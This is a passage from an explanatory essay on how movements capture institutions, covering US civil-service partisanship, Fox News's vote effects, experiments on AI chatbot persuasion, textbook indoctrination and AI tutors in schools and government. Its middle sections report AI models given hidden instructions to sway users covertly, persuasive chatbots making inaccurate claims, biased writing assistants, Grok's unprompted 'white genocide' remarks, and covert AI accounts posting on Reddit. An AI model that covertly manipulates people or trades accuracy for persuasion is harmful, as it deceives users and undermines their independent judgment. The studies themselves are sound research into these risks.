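Some evidence supports part of this argument. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched federal personnel records to voter registrations. Democrats were overrepresented in the civil service, especially in senior posts, and career staff hardly changed when a new president took office. Cost overruns on contracts were about 8% higher when the official in charge belonged to the party that had lost the presidency. The researchers attribute this mainly to low morale. Sabotage would produce a different pattern, but a president might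 reasonably care about either problem.

Critics reply that Congress is also elected and wrote the laws that protect civil servants, so an official who refuses an unlawful order is carrying out a democratic decision. They also fear a return to the nineteenth-century practice of giving government jobs to party supporters, which Congress began to abolish in 1883. If officials work worse under a president they oppose, as the study of contracts suggests, filling the service with one party's supporters would only move the problem to the next president from the other party.

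The administration's case is reasonable for the few thousand people who draft policy. It is much weaker for universities, which don't exercise the president's power. A government may attach conditions to research money, but the argument from democratic control doesn't explain why it should decide which viewpoints a private university hires for.

### Speed, visibility and durability

The RSS needed 74 years to see its party lead a stable national government. Orbán replaced the constitution in under two years, and DeSantis's trustees replaced a college president in less than a month. Orbán and DeSantis did most of this in public, through laws and announced appointments, and opponents who noticed at once still couldn't stop them. But the openness later helped Magyar, who knew which offices Fidesz had created and who held them. Turkey's government, by contrast, guessed at hidden loyalties and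 punished many innocent people.

Capture from above lasts longest where appointees have secure posts and don't need their patron's money. Orbán's newspapers failed within months of his defeat, but thousands of Polish judges remain in office under a government that disputes their appointments. Some of the slower methods last even longer. American judges who took Henry Manne's economics course kept voting differently for years, and no election could undo what they had learned. Fidesz's investment in MCC might have had a similar effect in time, but most of the students MCC recruited after receiving the shares in 2020 had barely started their careers when the party lost power.

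## 2023 to 2026: AI in news and public opinion

Fidesz lost the 2026 election even though its allies owned hundreds of Hungarian news outlets. Controlling the news evidently doesn't guarantee victory, but it may win votes, and researchers in the United States have measured how many. Their results are a baseline for judging the influence of chatbots, which now answer questions that people used to look to newspapers to answer.

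### How many votes Fox News moved

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a conservative cable channel, in October 1996. Local cable companies had limited channel space and added Fox at different times, so by November 2000 about a fifth of American towns had it, while neighbouring towns often didn't. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared how the vote changed in 9,256 towns between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox. These towns hadn't been moving toward the Republicans before the channel existed, so Fox probably hadn't just gone to places that were already shifting. The effect came to about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election that George W. Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

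A small change in a town's vote can reflect a larger effect on the people who watched. Suppose Fox News arrives in a town and 10% of voters start watching, half of whom would have voted Republican anyway. If the Republican share then rises by half a point, Fox has persuaded one in ten of the other viewers. DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimates of this persuasion rate run from 3% to 28%. The range is wide mainly because the stricter of their two audience measures counted far fewer viewers.

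Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox did have it. With better data, the same method gives an effect of about 0.3 points. Martin and Yurukoglu also used differences in channel numbers, since people watch a channel more if it has a low number on their cable box. These numbers depended largely on when a local cable company had signed its contracts and had little to do with local politics. A typical difference in Fox's channel number led people to watch it for about 2.5 more minutes a week, which raised the Republican vote among those viewers by 0.3 points. For MSNBC, a more liberal channel, the estimate was close to zero but imprecise.

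They then built a model in which viewers choose channels close to their own views, and those channels pull them further in the same direction. In it, removing Fox would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect increased because Fox's audience and slant both grew. John McCain won about 46% of the vote in 2008, so the model implies that he would have won only about 40% without Fox. That estimate needs caution because it depends on assumptions about how opinions build up over years of viewing, which are very hard to test. Other work supports the direction of the effect. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024) conclude in *From viewers to voters* that Fox moved Americans' ideology and party loyalty to the right between 2000 and 2020.

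In a 2020 experiment reported in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) recruited 763 regular Fox viewers and offered 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, with weekly quizzes to check that they did. This group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly a month, two months before the presidential election. According to Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, they remained firmly conservative but became more supportive of voting by mail, more critical of Donald Trump and more likely to agree that Fox would not report his mistakes. Their views on policing, race and climate change hardly changed.

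Two months later the participants had returned almost completely to their old viewing habits and opinions. Although the experiment's effect faded quickly, Fox's effect could still grow over many years if a channel's influence lasts roughly as long as people keep watching it. Before the experiment, these viewers had watched an average of 14 hours of Fox's evening programmes every week.

### Nine minutes with a chatbot

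Unlike a television channel, a chatbot can answer one person's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how persuasive this makes it. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position. The 707 issues covered positions from both left and right. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the chatbot, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

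The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across versions of the test. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The points measure agreement with a statement, and a person who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees with it, so the result isn't directly comparable with Fox News's effect on votes.

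Giving the models personal information added less than half a point to their persuasiveness on average, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Instructions made a bigger difference. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

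Post-training, in which a developer shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from text, mattered even more. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o, of the same size but with different post-training, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade the listener most, and sent only that reply. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A political group without much money could probably do the same.

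The most persuasive methods led the models to make more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because a model told to invent facts was no more convincing. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that makes 22 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

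### Against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report a second set of experiments, which compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching the debaters against the model that had beaten them narrowed the gap slightly, but no individual debater did better than the AI's average.

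The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Its advantage seems to come more from volume than from insight into people. It could be smaller in speech, where people can't take in 300 words at once. Participants were also bad at spotting errors, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

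AI also did better than professional fundraisers. People could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 7 pence more.

Voters who already have a candidate are harder to move. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland.

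Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 trials, about 40% remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people from the contests with debaters and other human persuaders, five to ten months after they had taken part. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which is surprisingly still detectable so long after one short conversation. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also gone.

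### From one conversation to years of use

People may use the same chatbot every day for years, and an experiment with a single conversation can't show whether the effects add up. A simple model shows why this matters. Let k be the number of points that each conversation adds, and d the share of the effect that remains when the next one comes. If every conversation works as well as the first, the effect just after a conversation rises over time toward

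k / (1 − d)

If people have a conversation every month that shifts their opinion by 10 points, and 40% of the effect remains a month later, the total shift approaches about 17 points after each conversation and falls to about 7 before the next. If they have one conversation a year and 15% of the effect remains a year later, the total approaches about 12 points and falls to about 2. The frequency of such conversations therefore matters at least as much as how persuasive each one is.

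The assumption that every conversation works equally well is doubtful. People get used to an argument, and between conversations they hear other views from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots. They can also avoid the subject. Participants in the trials were paid to discuss politics, and few people choose to discuss it with a chatbot for nine minutes.

Chatbots already reach many voters. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Regular use for news was less common in 2025, when 9% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they got news from chatbots at least sometimes. That same year, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* found that 7% of people across 48 countries and territories, and 15% of those under 25, used chatbots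 for news every week. These 2025 figures have probably risen since.

But politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. In the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote. Broader political and social questions came up in nearly 6% of conversations.

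### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

These figures on Claude come from the one large experiment that has followed chatbot users for months. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Everyone spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden standing instructions (a system prompt) to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject would fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

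Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also estimated how participants would have voted in a hypothetical referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Hidden persuasion gained about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation gained 21.

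The chatbot had few chances to persuade participants about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested questions to the service, but 40% of participants never saw a mention. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as others, but the extra conversations made no difference to their views. This is evidence against the steady build-up in the formula, at least at such low exposure.

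Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A clumsier attempt in May 2025 was easier to spot. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments, and news outlets soon reported it.

The experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to deliver hidden persuasion than of what a heavy dose would do. On average, participants had two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, with about 54 words on the subject in each. That is less than a minute of reading in eight weeks, compared with the 14 hours a week that Broockman and Kalla's participants had spent watching Fox. A side experiment on the same service had a bigger effect. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media with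 a chatbot instructed to defend it, opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Velez and colleagues changed only the instructions, but a company could also change a model's post-training. Whoever shapes a model could give it a general lean, rather than a single argument, and so affect its answers on hundreds of subjects. Velez and colleagues reply that outsiders could detect a general lean more easily, by repeatedly asking the model the same questions. That is a reasonable answer about detection, but no experiment has run long enough to measure how much such a lean would change the model's users over several years.

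### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant makes suggestions while people are putting their opinions into words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Half of these assistants had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good, and half that it is bad.

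People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side in any given sentence. They wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only about 11% entirely from the assistant, so they weren't just accepting whatever it offered. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant shifted opinion in the other direction. Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations, far smaller than the effect on the posts themselves.

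Few people noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced or unreasonable. This may be because the suggestions worked by directing attention rather than by argument. They influenced writers from the first sentence, whereas an argument would have persuaded them gradually. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging suggestions had become central to the work and left less time for thinking of ideas. The writers felt in full control because they could always change the text.

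Jakesch and colleagues' experiment covered one session on a subject on which many people have no fixed view, and nobody measured how long the effect lasted. Later work by Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on other subjects, including the death penalty, and warning people about the bias didn't prevent the shifts. The assistants in these studies were probably much more biased than ordinary products. But hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft or polish their writing, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). If many of them use the same model, their readers will also see more of the opinions it is biased towards.

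### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability to produce facts quickly can also make people better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons, and a chatbot answered those reasons. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than their own open conversation about basic income had.

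This lasted longer than most political persuasion does, possibly because a specific factual error, once corrected, doesn't return as easily as a general attitude. But the method depends on a model that tries to be accurate. Other experiments have used AI to make people believe conspiracy theories, and participants in the debating experiments reported learning as much from false claims as from true ones. So a chatbot could reduce false beliefs in one country and spread them in another, depending on who runs it.

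### Fake majorities

People also change their behaviour because of what others around them seem to think. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large a determined minority has to be to change a group's habits. The researchers put people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, paired members looked at a picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used the same alternative.

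These people failed when they made up less than about 25% of a group, but at 25% or more, most of the group switched to the new name. In one case, a single extra person made the difference. This happens because players choose a name based on what their recent partners said. When the minority is small, few players meet several of its members in a row. As it grows, more players do and switch to the new name, so others hear it more often and switch too.

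In the researchers' model, the 25% threshold depends on how many past meetings people remember. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes other experiments in which a minority's version of something beat the majority's because it fitted more easily with how people think. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports a repeat of the naming game with groups of AI agents. The agents settled on shared names without central direction, and a stubborn minority could overturn those names, but the size it needed varied widely between models. The experiment shows that AI agents can influence one another, which matters if they come to do much of the world's writing, but it doesn't show that they can tip a group of people into a new convention.

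In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that a single operator could run thousands of fake accounts, each with its own history and style, that work together to make an opinion look popular. To make up a quarter of the contributors on a forum where 300 real people regularly post, the operator would need 100 fake accounts. Running that many convincing accounts for months is expensive with paid staff but cheap with AI. In 2025, moderators of a Reddit forum for debating opinions revealed that University of Zurich researchers had used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there over several months without the members' knowledge.

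The naming game differs from politics in one important way, because its players had no reason to prefer one name to another and earned money only by agreeing. People who oppose abortion or immigration don't give up their view because a quarter of the accounts in a forum disagree, and they can leave for a forum where most members agree with them. Fake accounts are more likely to sway people on matters where they mainly want to fit in, such as which words are polite or which opinions are safe to express at work. Such conventions still matter to a movement that wants its ideas to pass for common sense. But the experiments haven't tested whether a simulated minority can change a real political norm, so the warning about fake accounts is still a forecast. Such a minority would also be much harder to create on sites that verify their users.

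## AI in schools and universities: from textbooks to tutors

Pupils are less free than adults using a chatbot to avoid arguments they dislike, because their school decides what they study and tests them on it. Movements and governments have therefore put a lot of effort into textbooks, and researchers have measured the results in a few cases. AI tutors are too new for comparable evidence, so the textbook studies are the best guide to how a slanted tutor might influence pupils.

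### The Daughters' checklist

The United Daughters of the Confederacy (UDC), founded in 1894, was an organisation of white Southern women seeking to vindicate the side their parents and grandparents had fought for in the American Civil War. It promoted the "Lost Cause", a version of history in which the South had fought for states' rights rather than slavery. Cox (2003), in *Dixie's Daughters*, describes how UDC members monitored the books in white public schools, visited classrooms, ran essay contests and supplied portraits of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. Some teachers were members themselves.

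The movement published its standards in *A Measuring Rod to Test Text Books, and Reference Books*, a pamphlet of about 1919 by Mildred Lewis Rutherford. She warned school boards not to reject a book merely because it left out somebody's grandfather, but told them to reject any book that "says the South fought to hold her slaves", calls the war a rebellion or describes slaveholders as cruel. A committee of Confederate veterans approved the pamphlet's main outline, which makes similar claims about slavery and secession. The committee also asked Southern libraries to write "Unjust to the South" on the title page of every book that fell short of the pamphlet's standards.

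Centralisation helped the UDC in North Carolina. By 1906 a new state commission had taken over most textbook choices from local boards, which left the UDC with only one body to lobby, according to Facing South's *Twisted Sources* (2019). The governor promised to appoint sympathetic members. In 1920 the commission nevertheless approved a history by David Muzzey that named slavery as the cause of the war. The UDC wrote letters, went to the newspapers and protested to the governor. The state bought its books on two-year contracts, so the commission didn't drop the book until 1922.

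Some publishers sold a milder edition in the South, and others may have changed their books for everyone. *Mint Julep*, a comparison of three Northern and three Southern textbooks, concludes that Northern ones had adopted Lost Cause accounts by the early twentieth century, apparently to please Southern readers. The sample is small, but the commercial motive is plausible.

The UDC's campaign is one of the best-documented cases of institutional capture. The group published a plan, had members on the textbook commissions of North Carolina and Texas at various times, and changed at least one decision that went against it. Its effect on pupils' beliefs is much less clear. Facing South connects the campaign with a 2011 poll in which 48% of Americans said the war was mainly about states' rights and 38% said slavery. But 60% of respondents under 30 chose states' rights, though they had started school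 after a federal court made Mississippi give up its Lost Cause textbooks in 1980. The UDC's power was also declining by the 1930s, yet segregationist state governments went on commissioning such books for decades, evidently for reasons of their own.

### China's staggered reform

Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government introduced new politics textbooks in high schools, with the declared aim of shaping pupils' beliefs. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the timing of the rollout to measure the effect. Provinces switched in different years, and each began with the pupils just entering high school. Two pupils from the same province, one year apart, could therefore study different books for three years and prepare for different university entrance exams.

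Suppose one province switched in 2008 and another kept the old books that year. If trust in officials is 5 points higher among the first province's 2008 entrants than among its 2007 entrants, but only 1 point higher in the second province, the new books account for the 4-point difference. The same kind of comparison was used to measure the effect of Henry Manne's economics course on judges. Richer provinces tended to switch first, but the results held when the researchers allowed for a separate trend in each province.

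The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013, up to four years after the students had left school. Those who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common and considered China more democratic. They were also warier of unrestricted democracy and free markets. The government had wanted all of these changes. They were about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, enough to move an average student ahead of another 4% to 8% of the group.

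The government had less success with its other aims. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity didn't change significantly, and neither did political activity such as voting. Support for protecting the environment fell slightly instead of rising, perhaps because students saw it as a threat to economic growth.

Only 18.6% of Peking University's undergraduates answered the survey. Students who get into the university have learned their textbooks unusually well, so the effect may be larger there than elsewhere. But the university also has a reputation for liberal students, who should be harder to persuade. The textbooks' effect didn't differ significantly between students who followed foreign media and those who didn't, so access to other sources may protect pupils less than one would expect.

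At the American flagship university described earlier, instructors' party affiliation had no detectable effect on their students' affiliation. The two studies measured different things in very different countries, but together they suggest that material everyone must learn for an exam can matter more than the teacher's politics.

### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

The Chinese survey covered a few years, while *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 to look for effects that had lasted more than half a century. It classed people as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to all three questions asked only about Jews, such as whether Jews had too much influence in the world. Among people born outside the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. The rate was 5.8 percentage points higher among those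 born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended.

The difference was greatest in places where antisemitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912, so the teaching seems to have worked best where it confirmed what families already believed. The number of radios and cinema seats in a town had no effect, which suggests that schools and youth organisations mattered more than broadcasts and films. But school and the Hitler Youth were both compulsory throughout the country, so nobody can separate their effects. These children also grew up during a war, under a dictatorship that silenced its critics. Their answers show how long the effects of early teaching can last under extreme conditions, but an ordinary school has far less control over what children hear.

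### From one book to many conversations

North Carolina took two years to drop one history book, and China took six to introduce its new curriculum in nearly every province. The operator of an AI tutor can rewrite its system prompt in an evening, and every school that uses it will have the new version the next morning. The operator can reverse a bad change just as quickly, if anyone notices it. If every school changed at once, researchers also couldn't make the comparison that Cantoni and colleagues relied on, because no province would still be using the old version.

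Slant would also be harder to notice in an AI tutor than in a textbook. Anyone could buy Muzzey's book, and critics of India's recent textbook cuts could compare the old and new editions, but a tutor has a different conversation with every pupil. If a slant appeared in one conversation in a thousand, a parent who read all 200 of a child's conversations in a year would have an 18% chance of seeing even one example, and would probably take it for a mistake. An auditor who read 3,000 conversations chosen at random from the whole country would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

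Auditors can put the same questions to an AI tutor many times, although they can test an earlier version only if someone has kept it. Its conversations with students also leave a record, unlike most of what teachers say in class. If the operator gave independent auditors access to that record, an AI tutor could be easier to check than a teacher.

An AI tutor can influence a pupil without stating an opinion, because its questions direct the pupil's attention. If a pupil is writing about a strike, for example, the tutor might ask about the workers' wages or about the employer's losses. The experiment with biased writing assistants suggests that people rarely notice this kind of influence.

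### Who controls the tutors

Estonia's AI Leap programme began in 2025. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that the pilot year included all 154 Estonian upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 pupils. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* reports that participation is voluntary, however. The pupils' app is based on ChatGPT but asks questions before it helps. If a pupil requests an essay on Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for.

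AI Leap's organisers chose the model after negotiating with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes how University of Tartu researchers worked with OpenAI to change the app's behaviour. Estonian psychologists wrote 19 criteria for testing the app, and the programme adjusts it when it falls short. The criteria Apolitical lists are about good teaching, such as prompting pupils to catch their own mistakes, not political balance. OpenAI still controls the underlying model. Researchers can study pupils' conversations as part of a trial, but the programme doesn't allow the conversations to be used to train the model. Apolitical mentions no audit by anyone outside the programme.

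Pupils got access in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 of the 20,000 had activated accounts, and just under half of those, or fewer than one in five of all the pupils, used the app each week. In May the education minister, Kristina Kallas, said about half of the pupils were using it, according to Fintechnews Baltic's *Estonia Brings AI into Classrooms* (2026). AI Leap planned to add 10,000 new tenth-graders and 28,000 vocational students in the autumn. The programme is expanding in both general and vocational education, according to a November headline on Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching*.

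El Salvador's plan is larger and much less detailed. In December 2025 President Nayib Bukele's government and xAI announced that Grok would reach more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. The government chose the model, but the announcement didn't settle who would write the tutor's instructions or who could read the conversations. Pupils and parents have reason to ask, because Grok made unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in May 2025, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its system prompt.

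The Chinese government, which wanted textbooks to shape pupils' beliefs, also supervises AI tutors, and regulates them as it does other chatbots. Since August 2023 its rules have required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and developers must register services that could influence public opinion. In May 2025 the education ministry issued guidelines saying that primary pupils shouldn't use open-ended text generators on their own, and that schools should choose tools from approved lists. Developers can change a tutor's instructions only within limits set by the state. The regulator can demand information about training data and algorithms, but the rules give independent researchers no such right.

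Universities are also buying access to AI. In February 2025, California State University announced that it would provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students. One contract can put the same model on 23 campuses, but lecturers still choose the reading and mark students' work.

### Teachers, families and rival models

Teachers may limit a tutor's influence in schools too. Principals run AI Leap locally and are responsible for its results, according to Euronews (2026), and teachers decide how much to use the app. Teachers can also correct what the tutor tells students, though their corrections don't always make teaching more accurate. In 1905 the UDC was pleased to report that the school superintendent in Charlotte, North Carolina, had promised that his teachers would "correct orally" any textbook that was unfair to the South.

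The German results suggest that a slanted AI tutor would more easily reinforce the views pupils already hear at home than replace them.

Pupils also use other models. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were using commercial tools for schoolwork before AI Leap gave them its app. A pupil who distrusts one answer can get another in seconds, but this helps only if the models have different biases and the pupil has some reason to check. The Chinese students who followed foreign media also had other sources of information.

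The best argument for tutors is that they have room for more than one account. A textbook might give the causes of the Civil War two pages. A tutor can explain how a Confederate veteran, a formerly enslaved person and a modern historian would describe them, then help the pupil test each account against the evidence. Rutherford's checklist would have been much harder to enforce against such a tutor, unless her supporters had controlled its instructions.

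Exams may matter as much as textbooks or tutors. China rewrote its university entrance syllabus to match the new textbooks, which gave pupils a strong reason to learn them. If an AI tutor contradicts what the examiners want, most pupils will probably follow the examiners.

### Measuring a tutor's influence

No published study appears to have measured how an AI tutor affects pupils' political or moral views over a school year. The persuasion trials with adults lasted weeks at most, apart from later follow-ups, and none of the participants had an exam to pass. The University of Tartu is working with Stanford University and OpenAI on a large randomised trial of the Estonian app, with results due later in 2026. The trial measures learning, motivation, persistence and self-regulation, but Apolitical's list of outcomes doesn't include political views. OpenAI is also helping to evaluate a product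 based on its own model.

A suitable trial would randomly assign schools to one of two tutors that teach equally well but differ measurably in political slant. Whole schools would get the same tutor because classmates talk to each other. Secretly instructing a tutor to push children toward one side would be unethical, so researchers would have to compare models that schools might buy anyway and tell families how they differ. They would survey pupils before the school year, at its end and a year later. They would also keep every version of both tutors and record how much each pupil used them.

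Such a trial could detect effects about as large as those of the Chinese textbooks. With the usual standards (5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the smallest effect it could reliably find, in standard deviations, is roughly

2.8 · √(2 · (1 + (m − 1)·ρ) / n)

Here m is the number of pupils who answer in each school, n is the number who answer in each half of the trial, and ρ is the share of the variation in views that lies between schools. If half the pupils in Estonia's 154 schools answered, m would be about 65 and n about 5,000. With ρ at 5%, the trial could detect an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, close to the lower end of the Chinese results.

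Low use would make an effect much harder to find. If only one pupil in five used the tutor regularly, and the tutor didn't affect the others, regular users' views would have to move by more than half a standard deviation to produce that average. That is a larger shift than the open conversation about basic income produced in adults. The trial would therefore need schools that use the tutor in ordinary lessons, or many more schools than Estonia has.

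## AI in government offices and courts

After a minister announces a policy, officials interpret the law behind it, write the detailed rules and decide individual cases. This lets them soften the policy, and they can also delay the work, leak information or refuse to carry out orders. A movement that has just won an election therefore controls less of the state than it seems to, and a movement that loses may keep some influence if it has supporters in the civil service. If AI does more of this work, officials will have fewer chances to resist.

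Resistance can matter a lot. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024, he sent troops to parliament. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. Within three hours, parliament voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon the following April, gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

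Officials can also resist policies that voters chose. In their study matching US personnel files to voter registrations, Spenkuch and colleagues cite reports that staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fought the first Trump administration's rollback of environmental rules by refusing to comply and leaking confidential information.

### What US personnel records show

Such reports don't show how common resistance is. The researchers' own data are broader, covering nearly 3 million federal employees from 1997 to 2019, about two thirds of whom the researchers found in voter files. The data leave out the Defense Department and some other sensitive agencies. In 15 states that don't record voters' parties, the researchers relied on a data company's predictions of party.

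Democrats made up about half of career staff throughout the period. The Republican share fell from 32% to 26%, according to the study's first version, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), and independents made up the difference. Democrats held 63% of senior executive posts, which rank just below presidential appointees, according to a university summary, *Study finds the cost of partisanship among federal workers* (2021). Democrats tended to have more education and stay longer, which explains most of their advantage in seniority. The pattern looks more like self-selection than deliberate placement.

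A change of president greatly altered the party makeup of political appointees, who hold about 0.24% of posts. Democrats were about 80% of appointees under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, and about 30% under George W. Bush and Donald Trump. Among career staff, the president's party changed the Democratic share by an estimated 0.2 percentage points. Departures didn't generally rise when a president left office. They tripled at the EPA after Trump's first victory, but about as many Republicans as Democrats left.

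To estimate the effect on cost overruns, the researchers followed 15,187 officials who manage government contracts and compared each official's results under presidents of different parties. The overrun, meaning the extra cost as a share of the original price, averaged 18.6%. It was about 1.1 percentage points lower when the official and the president shared a party, so a mismatch raised the average overrun by about 6%. (The 2021 version, with fewer than half as many officials, estimated 8%.) For contracts of at least $25,000, the effect was 1.8 points, or $18,000 on a $1 million contract.

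Republicans under Democratic presidents showed the same pattern, so Guo Xu, one of the researchers, rejects the idea that a "deep state" was slowing things down. In surveys, staff reported less effort and weaker attachment to their agency's mission when the other party held the White House. But managing a building contract rarely raises questions of conscience, and the study can't show how often an official stops an unlawful order.

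### Announcements and actual use

The US Department of Transportation has one of the most ambitious plans for AI in administration. The news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department wanted to use Google's Gemini to draft federal regulations. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues "We want good enough" and wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

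The documented use was much smaller. A staff member said the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished. The document Gemini produced at the demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Zerzan called his department the "point of the spear", but a senior technology official in the administration told ProPublica that such talk was "very much a marketing thing".

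The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative AI tool for analysing public comments on proposed rules. This could matter as much as drafting, because officials who read only an AI summary of the comments won't see any objection it omits. An associate of Elon Musk's cost-cutting office pitched the housing department SweetREX, an AI tool for finding regulations to cut, but the campaign group Public Citizen says it is unclear whether anyone used it.

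In January 2025 the British government announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. That May it reported testing one of them, Consult, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Ministers said the results were nearly identical to the officials' own analysis. In a separate trial of Microsoft's Copilot, 20,000 officials estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The business department found no good evidence that such savings had made its own staff more productive. The welfare department has used AI to sort the roughly 25,000 letters it receives each day and pick out people in urgent need. Claimants whose letters the system misses may wait longer without any official having decided that they should.

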